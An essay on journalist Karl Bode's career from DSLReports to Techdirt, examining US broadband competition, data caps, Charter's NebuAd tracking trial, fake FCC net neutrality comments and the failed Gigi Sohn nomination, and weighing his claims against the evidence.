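# Karl Bode: from broadband reporter at DSLReports to technology policy writer at Techdirt

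## Karl Bode's career in outline and the US broadband market

Karl Bode is a Seattle-based freelance journalist who writes about internet providers, the officials who oversee them and the media business. From 2001 to 2018 he edited the news on DSLReports, a website where Americans compared and complained about their internet service providers (ISPs). He now contributes regularly to Techdirt, a technology policy blog, and reports for the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a nonprofit that promotes community broadband, meaning networks owned by cities, cooperatives or other local bodies. His main complaint has hardly changed in that time. He argues that a few cable and phone companies face too little competition and spend heavily on lobbying to keep it that way.

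### From law-firm IT to a newsletter

According to the Video History Project's *Karl Bode* (2011), Bode comes from Binghamton, New York, and spent most of a decade working in information technology for law firms in Manhattan. In a podcast interview from about 2019 (the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Transcript*), he recalled going from city to city installing frame relay, an older kind of business data line, to get the firms' offices running. He spent a lot of time dealing with Verizon, the phone company, and could not understand why very simple things became so complicated. DSL, which carries internet traffic over ordinary copper phone wires, was just appearing. Looking into it became a hobby, and DSLReports, a site he already frequented, eventually hired him to write about the industry.

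Bode has since described his early role at DSLReports more grandly. In the 2026 note *About The Fine Print* he calls himself a "co-creator" of the site, while *Karl Bode's Techdirt Profile* (2026) says he "helped build" it. Wikipedia's article *DSLReports* credits Justin Beech alone with creating the site in 1999 and lists Bode as editor from 2001. The plainer version fits the dates better, though Bode may well have built the news side after arriving two years after the launch. He told the podcast that he wrote most of the content while Beech ran the site from Australia. Bode usually says he worked there for about 15 years, but Wikipedia's dates make it 17, ending when the site laid him off in July 2018. The site went offline in 2025.

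Bode also wrote for Techdirt long before then. The Video History Project already listed it among his employers in June 2011. By the time of the 2019 interview, he was also writing for Vice. Its technology site, Motherboard, ran his telecom stories in 2021, including one on phone outages after Hurricane Ida. The Daily Dot's author page, *Karl Bode*, has stories from 30 June 2022 to 23 May 2023, most of them about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telecom and broadcasting. Bode describes his work for The Verge as occasional.

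Bode's start at the Institute for Local Self-Reliance is harder to date. *New Report*, the Institute's article on a report he published in July 2022, mentions that he had been writing for it "recently", which suggests he began in 2021 or 2022. In 2026 he launched a newsletter, *The Fine Print*, because he believed the corporate press no longer explains corporate power honestly.

### Two wires into the house

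The phone company ran a pair of copper wires to most American homes for calls, and the cable company ran a coaxial line for television. Each was usually the only company of its kind in its territory. When people began to want the internet at home, both companies sold it over the lines they already had. A third company had to build a new network street by street and then win customers from two rivals that had paid for theirs years before.

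The Telecommunications Act of 1996 offered a way around this for a while. It made local phone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors, and small ISPs sold service over lines they did not own. The FCC withdrew most of those duties for broadband in the early 2000s. According to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Techdirt* page, Dane Jasper, who runs the California provider Sonic, has described on Techdirt's podcast how the country went from having thousands of ISPs to one or two for most households. Other countries kept their network-sharing rules. In *FCC Broadband Study Argues for Open Access*, Corbin (2009) reported that a Harvard review commissioned by the FCC had found such policies central to the first move to broadband in most of the high-performing countries.

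Bode built his 2022 report around the same idea. *Just a Click Away*, published by Techdirt's think tank, the Copia Institute, proposes that one body own the fiber and many ISPs sell service over it, so that a customer could change provider online in seconds. According to the report, many phone companies left their DSL lines as they were because replacing copper with fiber costs much more than upgrading a cable network, and investors disliked the slow return on fiber. Households that wanted modern speeds often had only the cable company to choose, and cable gained 95 percent of the 2.95 million broadband subscribers that the big providers added in 2021. In apartment buildings, some ISPs got around the FCC's 2008 ban on exclusive deals with landlords by signing the building's wiring over to the landlord or by barring rivals from advertising inside.

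In the same report Bode put the cable giants' share of fixed-line broadband at 70 percent "and growing". The claim of growth no longer holds. *Broadband Convergence Is Creating More Competition* (Scherer and Kane, 2025), a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, uses FCC data to show that cable's share of all broadband connections fell from 63.3 percent in 2022 to 59 percent in 2024. Fiber rose from 19.8 to 24.5 percent, and fixed wireless (home internet over a mobile network) rose from 2.9 to 6.8 percent. Bode had said on the podcast in 2019 that people were wrong to expect 5G to make everything competitive "in no time". He was right about the timing, but fixed wireless has since grown faster than any other technology.

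### How many homes have no choice

The answer depends on what counts as a provider, and much of the argument between Bode and the industry's defenders comes down to that.

The official standard for fast service is 100 megabits per second (Mbps) down and 20 up. In its annual report, the FCC (2026) found that 96.9 percent of Americans could get at least one ground-based service at that speed in June 2025, and that 43.4 percent could get three or more. With satellite included, 77 percent had three or more. The agency's announcement gives no figure for people with two ground-based options, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. Starlink is the only low-orbit satellite ISP selling to US consumers, and satellite service at that speed is available virtually everywhere, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments*. The 77 percent with at least three options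 therefore have roughly two or more ground-based ones, which leaves about 23 percent of Americans with one ground-based provider or none. If the same share applies to the roughly 127 million US households, that is about 29 million homes.

That is an improvement from December 2023, when the share was still above a third, according to the FCC data used in the Benton Institute's *More Than a Third of Americans Have Access to One or No Broadband Provider*. Some of the gain comes from fixed wireless, though. A late-2025 analysis by the consulting firm Cartesian, reported by PhoneArena, counted only fiber and cable companies and found that only just over half of households could choose between two or more.

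Trade groups choose different but compatible figures from the same range. The cable industry's association, NCTA, emphasizes the 77 percent figure. INCOMPAS, which represents smaller competitors, told the FCC this year that roughly 60 percent of locations have only one or two providers at meaningful speeds.

Scherer and Kane go furthest in the other direction, with 94 percent of locations having at least two choices. They reach this figure by adding one satellite provider to the count at every address in the country. Without that provider, the 94 percent is the share of locations with at least one ground-based service, which measures availability. It measures competition only if Starlink is a real substitute for a wired connection. They argue that it is, since a 4K film needs about 15 Mbps and a group video call about 4, and few households would notice the difference. Bode's answer, in the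 Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Starlink, Caps, and Consumer Concerns*, a podcast from October 2024, was that the service cost $120 a month plus equipment and would become very slow if too many people joined. Later evidence tends to support Bode on capacity. The testing firm Ookla found that Starlink customers got 100/20 Mbps speeds 44.7 percent of the time, and New Street Research expects satellite to end up with seven percent of the US market, as Neenan (2026) reports in *Many Fiber Market can Support Multiple ISPs, CostQuest Says*. A competitor of that size may hold prices down in rural areas, but it seems unlikely to put much pressure on Comcast in cities.

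Their better evidence is that US broadband has an average net profit margin of 7 percent, compared with 8.7 percent across all industries. A comfortable monopoly would be expected to earn more. But the industry-wide average combines neighborhoods that have four providers with neighborhoods that have one, and Bode's complaint is about neighborhoods with one.

All of these counts rely on what ISPs report, a weakness that *The 2026 FCC Broadband Report* (2026), a post on the telecom blog POTs and PANs, points out in the newest figures. The counts used to be worse because, as Bode explains in *Just a Click Away*, the FCC for years treated a whole census block as served if an ISP claimed it could reach a single home there.

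### What the FCC can do

The FCC has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent. It licenses broadcasters and the use of the airwaves, rules on many telecom and media mergers, pays subsidies for rural networks and publishes the coverage maps. Congress also requires it to judge every year whether broadband is reaching everyone quickly enough, and to assess the state of competition every two years. By its own count, the agency has approved $130 billion in deals since January 2025.

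The FCC does not set home internet prices, but a New York law that took effect in January 2025 caps them at $15 a month for low-income households. The FCC licenses local stations but not cable channels or national news companies, and Bode pointed out in March 2026 that it had not refused to renew a license in decades.

Net neutrality is the rule that an ISP may not block, slow or charge extra for particular internet traffic. Bode argues that a company like Comcast, which owns both NBC and the line into the house, has a reason to favor its own programs, and that customers with no other provider cannot respond by switching. The FCC adopted strong rules in 2015 by classing broadband with the telephone under Title II, the part of communications law written for utilities. It repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, but in January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the FCC had no authority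 to impose them. States such as California still have their own laws, though the Stanford Center for Internet and Society warns that taking $1.42 billion in federal broadband money would oblige California to stop enforcing its law. Scherer and Kane want Title II ruled out permanently because they see it as a remedy for monopoly and think the market no longer has one, so this dispute also depends on how one counts providers.

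Bode attributes the FCC's record to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is meant to oversee. The main evidence in *Just a Click Away* is the FCC's maps. For decades the agency based policy on the ISPs' own data while government auditors warned that the data were poor. That pattern is well documented. The motive is harder to establish, and showing capture takes evidence of influence as well as bad results, because officials who sincerely believed in light regulation might have done much the same.

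Bode's preferred remedy is local networks such as the city-owned one in Chattanooga, Tennessee, which he often cites and which Consumer Reports ranked as the country's top ISP. He blames industry lobbyists for state laws that stop other cities from copying it. The International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank, objects in *Dynamic Competition in Broadband Markets* (2024) that such networks often need taxpayer subsidies and amount to "predatory entry". Bode has also covered weaker cases, including the city network in Ashland, Oregon, in a story for the Institute listed on its author page *Karl Bode*. Critics have held up that network as a failure, and local officials were talking about selling it even though its finances were healthy.

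### Two registers

Christopher Mitchell, who hosts the Institute's podcast, opened the October 2024 episode by asking whether the Karl Bode who wrote for the Institute was the same one who wrote for Techdirt, because the voices were so different. Bode agreed that they were and said a freelancer has to judge what each audience is used to. Some outlets leave room for opinion and the occasional swear word, while for others he is doing "hard reporting" and wants only the data and facts. He said that most business coverage is about how a company can make more money, with consumer welfare "an afterthought", and that he tries to write from the consumer's side whatever the tone.

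The Institute stories are short and dry. One reports that the first phase of a city fiber network in Palo Alto, California, should reach around 20 percent of the city, or 6,500 homes and businesses. Another says that Mountain Home, Idaho, hopes to cut residents' prices by 25 to 35 percent. Readers can check claims like these against city records, but many of the numbers are plans, and the results three years later may be very different. The Institute wants cities to build networks, which may influence the stories it chooses, so readers who want to know how such networks usually turn out will need a wider sample.

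Bode's Techdirt posts combine reporting with opinion. In March 2026 he wrote about a plan by Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, to restrict telecom companies' use of foreign call centers. The post includes checkable facts: Carr was circulating the plan, Reuters had covered it, and Charter already keeps most of its support staff in the United States. Bode's main claim, that Carr wanted patriotic cover for coming layoffs, is a guess about motive. He writes "I suspect" three times, but the headline states the claim as fact. He relies on his long experience of covering Carr and cites no document or source inside the agency, yet he claims "100% certainty" that nothing Carr does is simply in the public interest. His experience makes the suspicion worth hearing but doesn't prove it.

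*Just a Click Away* falls somewhere between the two, because it makes an argument but cites sources in footnotes. The figure of 83 million Americans living under a broadband monopoly, which Bode credits to "third-party studies", comes from a 2020 report by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, the advocacy group he was writing for by 2022. Two other footnotes seem to be swapped. The sentence about what FCC data show on competition cites a news story about senators asking for a higher speed standard, and the sentence about raising the standard cites the FCC's report.

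## DSLReports, 2001 to 2018: reporting on internet providers through their customers

DSLReports was a review site with a very small newsroom. In the 2000s it also used the name BroadbandReports.com, and most other outlets called it that. Customers rated their internet providers there, and prospective customers could filter the reviews by area. Many large providers had more than a thousand reviews. The site also offered a speed test and tools that monitored a line for lost data, so customers with a bad connection could give the phone company measurements when they called.

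Most discussion took place in more than 200 forums, which eventually had 1.8 million registered users. Charter customers had a forum, as did customers of satellite providers such as HughesNet, and the site opened a thread under every news story. People could post anonymously, which suited employees who wanted to leak information but made it harder to know whom to believe.

On the 2019 podcast from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, Bode recalled spending about five years writing about little except Comcast installers falling asleep on customers' couches and accidentally burning houses down. Such stories, even if all true, are weak evidence of how often a company fails. Comcast had 14.1 million broadband customers in 2008, and people whose service works rarely join a forum to say so.

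The forums were better for finding out what a company had just done, because a reporter can check a letter or a new charge on a bill. MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology site, also often found leads there on Canadian telecom companies, according to its article *Long-running tech forum DSL Reports goes offline* (2025).

### The Beaumont memo

By 16 January 2008 DSLReports had published part of an internal memo from Time Warner Cable, then the second-largest US cable company. The company planned to bill new customers in Beaumont, Texas, by how much data they used, with a monthly allowance, extra charges above it and a website for tracking usage. Existing customers would be able to see their usage but would keep their flat rate at least until the company had studied the results. It might then extend the plan nationwide. According to the memo, the change would affect only the 5 percent of subscribers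 who together used more than half of the network's bandwidth.

The text of *Time Warner Cable Eyeing Overage Charges?* survives in a copy that a user named RadioPatrol pasted into another forum. DSLReports had spoken to several Time Warner Cable employees, none of whom had heard of the trial, and had called the press office without getting an answer. In an update, DSLReports reported that the company had confirmed the memo and that the caps would range from 5 to 40 gigabytes (GB) a month.

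The story described the plan as a way to get more revenue from heavy users. That was the site's own reading, since the passage it quoted from the memo doesn't mention that aim. BetaNews' *Time Warner Cable tests Internet bandwidth caps* (2008) repeated the revenue motive the next day. *Time Warner Cable to Test Tiered Bandwidth Caps*, posted on the technology discussion site Slashdot by the user I Don't Believe in Imaginary Property (2008), instead presented the plan as a fair way to share limited capacity, which isn't in the quoted passage either.

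Reuters credited the leak to BroadbandReports.com, which it called "an online industry forum". A company spokesman told Reuters that video was clogging the network, that a small minority caused most of the traffic and that most people wouldn't notice the difference. The spokesman Alex Dudley gave the public radio program Marketplace a weaker version of the memo's main statistic. In Milne-Tyte (2008), *Time Warner plans pay-for-data option*, he says that less than 5 percent of users are "at times" using up to half of the network. The memo had said more than half, without the qualifier "at times".

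DSLReports' follow-up on the size of the caps did more to weaken the company's argument. Techdirt's *Time Warner's Overage Caps May Be Set Very Low* (2008) pointed out that most of the talk had been about extreme users, and that a 5 GB cap seemed far too low to be aimed at them. The Associated Press later estimated that a gigabyte was about three hours of online video, so 5 GB would allow about half an hour a day.

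The trial began that June. The cheapest plan cost $29.95 a month with a 5 GB cap, and the most expensive cost $54.90 with a 40 GB cap, according to Next TV's *Time Warner Cable Prices Usage Caps In Texas Trial*. Each extra gigabyte cost $1, according to an Associated Press story carried by the television station 6abc. In 2009 the company tried to extend the test to Rochester, New York; Greensboro, North Carolina; and Austin and San Antonio, Texas. Customers protested, especially in Rochester, where the local congressman was preparing a bill to ban metered billing. On 16 April, after a call from Senator Chuck Schumer, the company shelved the plan in all four markets, but the Beaumont test continued. The company's chief executive, Glenn Britt, blamed "a great deal of misunderstanding", according to the Associated Press report *Time Warner Cable shelves some Internet cap plans* (2009).

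DSLReports made the plan public but deserves little credit for stopping it. The company went ahead after the leak and backed down 15 months later, when many more customers faced the charges and politicians had taken their side.

Bode probably wrote the Beaumont story, since he wrote most of the site's news, but the surviving copy has no byline. In a May 2008 op-ed signed "Karl", *Cable Broadband Users, Get Ready For Overage Fees*, he wrote that "we" broke the Time Warner Cable news. He used "I" for a second scoop, that Comcast was considering a 250 GB cap with a $15 charge for every 10 GB above it. The person who leaked the memo remains unknown.

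### Charter's letters

Customers supplied the news in the Charter case, but Bode had already interviewed Bob Dykes, chief executive of NebuAd, a California company that sold advertising based on people's browsing. He published the interview on 12 February 2008. *NebuAd* (Reed, 2008), an email to a technology mailing list, reproduced it in full under the byline "Karl".

NebuAd gave an ISP a free device that examined the contents of internet traffic as it passed, a method called deep packet inspection. One device could handle 10,000 to 30,000 customers. The device replaced identifiers such as a customer's internet address with a random number, matched the customer's searches and site visits against about 800 categories of interest, and recorded the matches. NebuAd used the matches to sell advertising and sent the ISP a check every month.

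Dykes told Bode that "multiple tens of ISPs" were working with NebuAd, but the company would not name them. Bode's write-up was fairly gentle. He thought NebuAd understood that it could not do business without protecting privacy, though he warned that outsiders had almost no way to check whether it did. He asked readers to watch their ISP's privacy policy and tell the site if NebuAd appeared in it.

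In May, Charter wrote to customers in Texas, Connecticut and other areas about an "enhancement" to their web browsing, which was advertising based on the sites they visited. A thread about it appeared in the DSLReports forum for Charter customers. ClickZ's *Charter Informs Customers of Web-Tracking Effort* credited BroadbandReports.com with the first report. It is impossible to tell whether Bode's appeal in February had prompted anyone to post.

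Consumerist, a consumer affairs blog, had picked up the story by 13 May. It added that customers who wanted to opt out had to send personal details through an unencrypted form. Kulawiec (2008) forwarded the report to a security mailing list in *Charter announces its intentions to spam its own customers*. The New York Times covered the letters on 14 May, and the same day network engineers were discussing the forum thread on the mailing list of NANOG, the North American Network Operators' Group. Jain (2008), in *Charter Communications going to sniff traffic for advertising?*, compared the plan to a TV station putting its own ads over the ones in a stadium, but noted that most people have only one internet connection and few alternatives. Another engineer in the NANOG thread doubted that Charter was intercepting traffic at all. Bode's interview had already explained how NebuAd did this, and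 Reed found the interview by searching for the company's name after reading about Charter in the Times.

ClickZ also reported that Ted Schremp, a senior vice president at Charter, defended the service. He said that the company had written to customers to be open with them, and that most people in its focus groups liked the service once they understood it. In Congress, Representatives Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Joe Barton, a Republican, objected to the opt-out. They wrote to Charter on 16 May that tracking people without their prior consent raised "substantial questions" under the privacy section of the Communications Act, according to *Lawmakers Concerned by Plans to Track Web User Activity, Disclose Data* (2008), from Markey's office.

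In June, Robb Topolski, a network engineer who had also contributed to DSLReports, tested NebuAd on the network of another ISP, WOW, for the advocacy groups Free Press and Public Knowledge. He found that NebuAd added hidden code to customers' browsing to load tracking cookies, apparently without the knowledge of the customers or the websites. Dykes had assured Bode that NebuAd was no longer putting ads on top of other companies' pages. Topolski's finding doesn't contradict that, but Bode's interview with the chief executive had not uncovered the hidden code.

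Charter dropped the pilot on 24 June, less than a week after Topolski's report. In *Charter Drops NebuAd Plans*, Mark (2008) traces the criticism to the congressmen's letter, but the forum thread and Consumerist's report came first. NebuAd lost its largest ISP customers and closed its US business in May 2009. DSLReports had more effect here than in Beaumont because customers raised the alarm before the tracking began, when Charter had committed only to a test.

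### The argument over usage caps

Homes in a neighborhood share the capacity of a cable line, so a few heavy users can slow down everyone else. Time Warner Cable argued that it was unfair for those users to pay the same as people who mostly read email. The industry analyst Gary Kim argued in *Test of Tiered Pricing for Broadband Access* (2008) that usage pricing was coming "because it has to", since video needs far more capacity than web pages and ISPs have to pay for that capacity.

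In a May 2008 op-ed, Bode called clear caps "vastly superior" to the undisclosed limits some ISPs were already enforcing by cutting off or slowing down heavy users. He even thought Comcast's 250 GB cap was generous, but he objected to the fees. He argued that with at most two providers in a typical market, investors would push for lower caps and higher charges, and a cable company could use both to make online video less attractive than its own television service. He also asked why, if a handful of people caused the trouble, Time Warner Cable did not move them to a business plan instead of putting a 5 GB cap on customers in its cheapest tier.

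He also had doubts about the meters, and some later complaints supported him. An AT&T customer quoted in a 2011 DSLReports story checked the company's meter against their own equipment and found it as much as 91 percent too low on some days and 4,700 percent too high on others. Community Networks, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's site, reprinted the comment. One household's readings can't show how common the problem was, but they gave customers billed by the meter reason to worry.

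By October 2024 Bode's position had hardened, and on the Institute for Local Self-Reliance podcast he called caps "a complete fabrication" with no technical purpose. The host, Christopher Mitchell, said that a limit that applies only at busy hours can reduce congestion, as some satellite ISPs' limits did, but a monthly cap also counts a video that someone uploads at 2 a.m., when the network has plenty of spare capacity.

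Comcast had largely given up the engineering argument by then. In August 2015 Jason Livingood, a Comcast vice president, wrote on Twitter that he did not know why the cap was 300 GB, because he worked in engineering and the cap was business policy. In a script leaked that November, Comcast told customer service staff not to describe caps as congestion management and to talk about fairness instead. Bode said on the podcast that Comcast had more or less admitted to "price gouging" in a leaked memo. If he meant the script, he was overstating it, although Comcast did concede his technical point there.

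The fairness argument can hold even without congestion, but it would be stronger if light users saved much money. According to Community Networks' *Usage Based Billing*, Time Warner Cable later offered some Texas customers $5 off if they stayed under 5 GB and charged them $1 for each gigabyte above that. A customer who went six gigabytes over the limit would pay more in extra charges than the discount was worth.

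Bode's best evidence that data caps depend on weak competition was where Comcast imposed them. In 2024 Comcast had no caps in the Northeast, where it competes with Verizon's fiber service, Fios. Fios doesn't reach every home there, so the match is inexact, but congestion would not explain why one region needed no caps.

His prediction that caps would shrink was wrong. Comcast's rose from 250 GB in 2008 to 1.2 terabytes by 2020, though household use also grew enormously, so a bigger cap was not necessarily a looser one. Fees did arrive, as he had warned, but at a lower rate than he had reported. The 250 GB cap carried no fee at first, and Comcast began charging $10 for every extra 50 GB in trials in 2012. In June 2025 Comcast began selling new plans with unlimited data while customers on older plans kept their caps, so whether a customer has a cap in 2026 depends largely on the plan. Comcast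 made the change while losing broadband customers to fiber and fixed wireless, which fits Bode's explanation for the caps better than it fits the providers'.

Regulators had little to do with it. The FCC opened an inquiry into data caps in October 2024. Bode welcomed the inquiry but doubted that the agency would ban caps or that a ban would survive in court.

### The layoff and the lost archive

DSLReports stopped publishing its own news on 2 July 2018, when it laid Bode off for lack of funding. Bode said the next year that Beech, the founder, had "kind of lost interest" in the site over time, so money may not have been the only reason. The site kept posting links to other outlets' stories every weekday, and its forums stayed open.

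On 15 January 2025 the site stopped loading. A notice later that month described it as "on vacation". In February, according to another notice, members and guests would have a read-only version for five minutes past each hour. That version had stopped working by the end of the month, and the whole site went offline on 26 March. The home page came back in August as it had been in January, but its links led only to error messages.

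The Internet Archive has copies of some pages, and readers pasted a few articles elsewhere, including Bode's op-ed on overage fees, which survives on a forum for aquarium keepers. These copies show what he argued, but they may lack a byline or a later correction, and they usually omit the discussion in which customers might have pointed out a mistake. People also tend to copy stories that attract attention, so the surviving articles probably contain proportionally more scoops and fewer errors than Bode's daily output did. They are therefore a poor basis for judging how often he was right.

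## Lobbying and the telecom regulator: fake comments, a blocked nominee and rural subsidies

Bode's later work focuses more on how ISPs got their way in Washington than on how they treated their customers. In late April 2017, while still at DSLReports, he became part of one such story. The FCC had asked for public comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, and someone filed one in Bode's name supporting the plan. It included a confession that he ran "an unregistered PAC", a kind of political fundraising group, at DSLReports. Consumerist's *FCC Has No Interest In Figuring Out Who Filed Fake Anti-Neutrality Comments* (2017) pointed out that Bode was well known for the opposite view on net neutrality.

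He complained at the end of May. In July, according to his Techdirt post *The FCC Insists It Can't Stop Impostors From Lying About My Views*, the acting head of the agency's consumer bureau replied that there were "limits" on its ability to delete comments, since it had to respond to every significant issue in the record. The official added that Bode could file another comment disowning the first. Several former FCC staffers and a telecom lawyer told Bode they knew of no such restriction. The agency did not reply when he asked what the legal limits were and which internet address the comment had come from. In 2019 he said on the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's podcast that there had been two such comments, though his 2017 post describes only one.

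### Where the fake comments came from

A federal agency that wants to change a rule usually has to publish its proposal, accept comments from anyone and consider them. The agency does not count comments as votes, but a large number on one side helps that side in the public argument. Astroturfing means paying for political support that looks spontaneous. Bode recalled on the podcast that AT&T and Verizon used to do it by setting up consumer groups that campaigned against consumers' interests. By 2017, he said, they had mostly switched to hiring middlemen.

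The FCC received more than 22 million comments that year and let organizations upload them in bulk. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* described in October 2019 how the upload records helped reporters trace one large batch to Broadband for America, an industry group that represented AT&T, Comcast and Cox, among others. The group hired the political strategist Ralph Reed, who hired a consultancy called Media Bridge, which in turn hired LCX Digital, a small California advertising firm, to find people who would sign comments.

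Media Bridge uploaded 1.9 million comments, or about 1.5 million without duplicates. BuzzFeed checked large samples of the email addresses against known data breaches and found that 94 percent belonged to victims of a single breach, at a company called Modern Business Solutions. Media Bridge answered that most Americans appear in some breached database, so a high match rate suggested that the people were real. That doesn't explain why the matches were concentrated in one breach. No other large uploader overlapped with this breach by more than 50 percent, and Media Bridge's comments reproduced oddities in the breached data, including a street address with underscores instead of spaces. Almost all of the other 6 percent seemed to come from a 2016 campaign about cable boxes. Of the roughly 100,000 names in that campaign, 99.9 percent appeared again a year later on comments about net neutrality.

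The New York attorney general, Letitia James, reached the same conclusions in May 2021. She found that Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each, according to Arbel (2021) in *New York Attorney General*. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. Internal documents described the aim as giving Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The hired firms were supposed to get each person's consent, but one copied about 1.4 million names from stolen records, BuzzFeed News reported in *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign*.

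James also found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, and that slightly more than half of those supported net neutrality. A 19-year-old in California had filed over 7.7 million, and another 1.6 million came from people her office could not identify. In July 2017 Bode had written that "the lion's share" of the bogus comments favored repeal, which was wrong for the proceeding as a whole. His May 2023 Techdirt post on the scandal, *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies*, doesn't mention the teenager. One teenager's stunt is still different from a campaign funded by the companies that the rules applied to, but readers needed the numbers for both.

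Bode said on the podcast that he was "almost positive" the ISPs knew what they were paying for. James found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud", and therefore no violation of New York law, although the organizers had ignored red flags and hidden the industry's role. Reed's lawyer told BuzzFeed that the vendors had given assurances about checking every name. Knowledge would be hard to prove because three sets of contractors stood between the industry group and the stolen data, and that may be part of the arrangement's appeal.

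The headline of Bode's 2023 post called a $615,000 penalty for LCX and two other firms a "wrist slap". Three more firms had agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, which brought the total to about $5 million, more than the whole campaign had cost. Bode's stronger complaint is that the contractors paid all of it and the ISPs paid nothing. He added that tools like ChatGPT would make such campaigns even cheaper.

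The fake comment in Bode's name doesn't fit the mass campaign well, because whoever wrote it knew where he worked and joked about it, whereas the contractors worked from lists. His case is better evidence of how little the FCC cared about impersonation than of what the industry did.

### The case for repeal

The FCC voted three to two for repeal on 14 December 2017. The majority's main reason, set out in the FCC's *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018), was legal. Title II's utility-style rules apply only to telecommunications services, which communications law defines as carrying a customer's information from point to point without changing it. An information service offers a way to retrieve, store or process information. The majority argued that broadband was an information service because people buy it to fetch web pages and store files, and because ISPs do some of the processing themselves,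 for instance by looking up the numerical address behind a website's name. The FCC had held the same position before 2015, with the Supreme Court's approval.

The majority argued on policy grounds that utility rules discouraged investment and that rules on ISPs' conduct cost more than they were worth. ISPs would still have to disclose how they managed traffic, which the majority thought would be enough to keep the internet open.

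Bode sees the repeal as a clear case of regulatory capture. The big ISPs wanted it, and the FCC's handling of the fake comments is hard to excuse. The agency denied BuzzFeed's request for server logs, and New York's attorney general said in November 2017 that six months of investigation had brought "no substantive response" from it. The public's view was also clear. The data scientist Jeff Kao estimated that 99.7 percent of the comments that people seemed to have written themselves favored keeping the rules.

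But the FCC had adopted those rules in 2015, also by three votes to two, after the industry had spent millions of dollars lobbying against them. Both votes followed party lines. If the agency was captured in 2017, it is odd that it had defied the industry two years earlier. The obvious difference is that a new president had changed the majority. Bode could answer that an industry needs only one party on its side and can wait for that party to take power. That may be true, but it describes an alliance between the industry and a party more than control of a regulator. The legal argument was also more than a pretext, since the court that struck down the restored rules in January 2025 read the law in much the same way.

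### What happened to the internet afterwards

Opponents of net neutrality have pointed out that the internet survived the repeal. Pai wrote in 2023 that the critics had been "diametrically wrong", in an article quoted by the Senate Republican Leader's office. Average US download speeds rose from 93 to 120 Mbps in the year after the repeal took effect in June 2018, according to the Washington Examiner's *Average internet speed up one year after net neutrality repeal* (2019).

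Figures in the same article weaken the case that repeal was the cause. Average speed rose from about 77 Mbps when the FCC voted to 93 when the repeal took effect six months later. That is about 2.7 Mbps a month before the rules ended, compared with about 2.3 a month afterwards. ISPs knew after the vote that the rules would end, but few can plan and build a network in six months.

On the 2019 podcast, Bode said ISPs were behaving because they feared a pending federal lawsuit and the new state laws. He said none of them wanted to change its business nationwide and then owe billions of dollars in California. Techdirt's *One More Time* (2019) makes the same argument against a Chicago Tribune editorial and adds that some ISPs were misbehaving anyway. AT&T was using data caps to disadvantage competitors such as Netflix, CenturyLink had blocked customers' internet access to show them ads, and mobile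 carriers were charging extra for high-definition video. These complaints are real, but much less serious than the harm many campaigners had predicted.

Reason's *One Year Ago Today, the FCC Killed the Internet* instead attributes the ISPs' good behavior to competition. If Comcast slowed down Hulu, a customer could watch it on a phone. Bode's theory is awkward because it fits either outcome, with the law explaining good behavior by ISPs and the repeal explaining bad behavior. Supporting it would require a case in which a state law visibly changed what a company did.

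In 2021, AT&T stopped exempting its own HBO Max service from customers' data caps after California's net neutrality law came into force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports net neutrality, says AT&T ended the policy across its whole network, not only in California. The law firm Perkins Coie expects state laws to influence ISPs elsewhere too, because many ISPs, especially wireless companies, sell the same service nationwide. This is good evidence for Bode's argument about this kind of favoritism, but it doesn't show that ISPs would have started blocking websites without such laws.

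The states were able to act because a federal appeals court threw out the repeal's ban on state rules in October 2019, though it upheld most of the repeal. As Techdirt's *The FCC To Field More Comments On Net Neutrality* explains, the judges reasoned that an agency that gives up its own authority over ISPs can't tell states what to do about them. Another appeals court later let California enforce its law. As of late 2026, laws like those in California and Washington are the only net neutrality rules in the country.

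### The seat that stayed empty

By the autumn of 2019 Bode was writing mostly for Motherboard, and the telecom stories on his author page there run to about September 2021. His Daily Dot stories begin in June 2022 and read almost like a continuation of the same series. In the summer of 2021 he was already asking why President Biden, nearly six months into the job, had not named a permanent FCC chair. With one seat empty, the commission was split two to two, and the Democrats could not pass anything the Republicans opposed.

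Motherboard also ran his story on a report that telecom companies had spent $234 million on lobbying over one two-year Congress, or $320,000 a day. That total doesn't show what the companies got for their money. Bode's usual example of what they got is state laws that restrict community broadband. He said on the podcast that companies like Comcast were "literally buying" these laws. That summer he reported on an Ohio budget amendment that would have crippled city networks, and none of the Republicans behind it would officially admit their support. That is about as close as public evidence gets to the behavior he describes. Ohio's lawmakers then dropped the amendment from the final budget.

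Biden took nine months to nominate Gigi Sohn, who had run the consumer group Public Knowledge and advised the FCC chairman behind the 2015 rules. She had three confirmation hearings in 16 months and withdrew on 7 March 2023. The next day, The Daily Dot published Bode's story, *How 3 Democrats’ last-minute dealings killed Gigi Sohn’s FCC nomination for good*.

Which three Democrats the headline refers to is not entirely clear. The story first blames Mark Kelly of Arizona, Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada and Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who had publicly announced his opposition. Then an unnamed source "familiar with the nomination roadblocks" describes what happened at the last minute and names Jacky Rosen, Kyrsten Sinema and Jon Tester. According to the source, these three would not vote Sohn out of committee without assurances that the full Senate would confirm her, and Cortez Masto's position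 made that impossible. Sinema was by then an independent. Axios had already reported that the three were wavering, and none of them answered Bode's questions.

The exclusive part of the story therefore rests on one anonymous account, apparently from someone who wanted Sohn confirmed. The account is plausible, because Manchin alone could not have blocked her confirmation. Democrats and their allies held 51 seats, so even with every Republican opposed, they could lose one vote and still win with the vice president's. A similar Techdirt post, *White House Anonymously Throws Gigi Sohn Under The Bus*, names Cortez Masto, Kelly and Manchin. The Daily Dot story also has some careless mistakes. It calls Commissioner Geoffrey Starks "Sparks", and it claims the law guarantees the president's party a majority at the FCC, when the law only limits each party to three seats.

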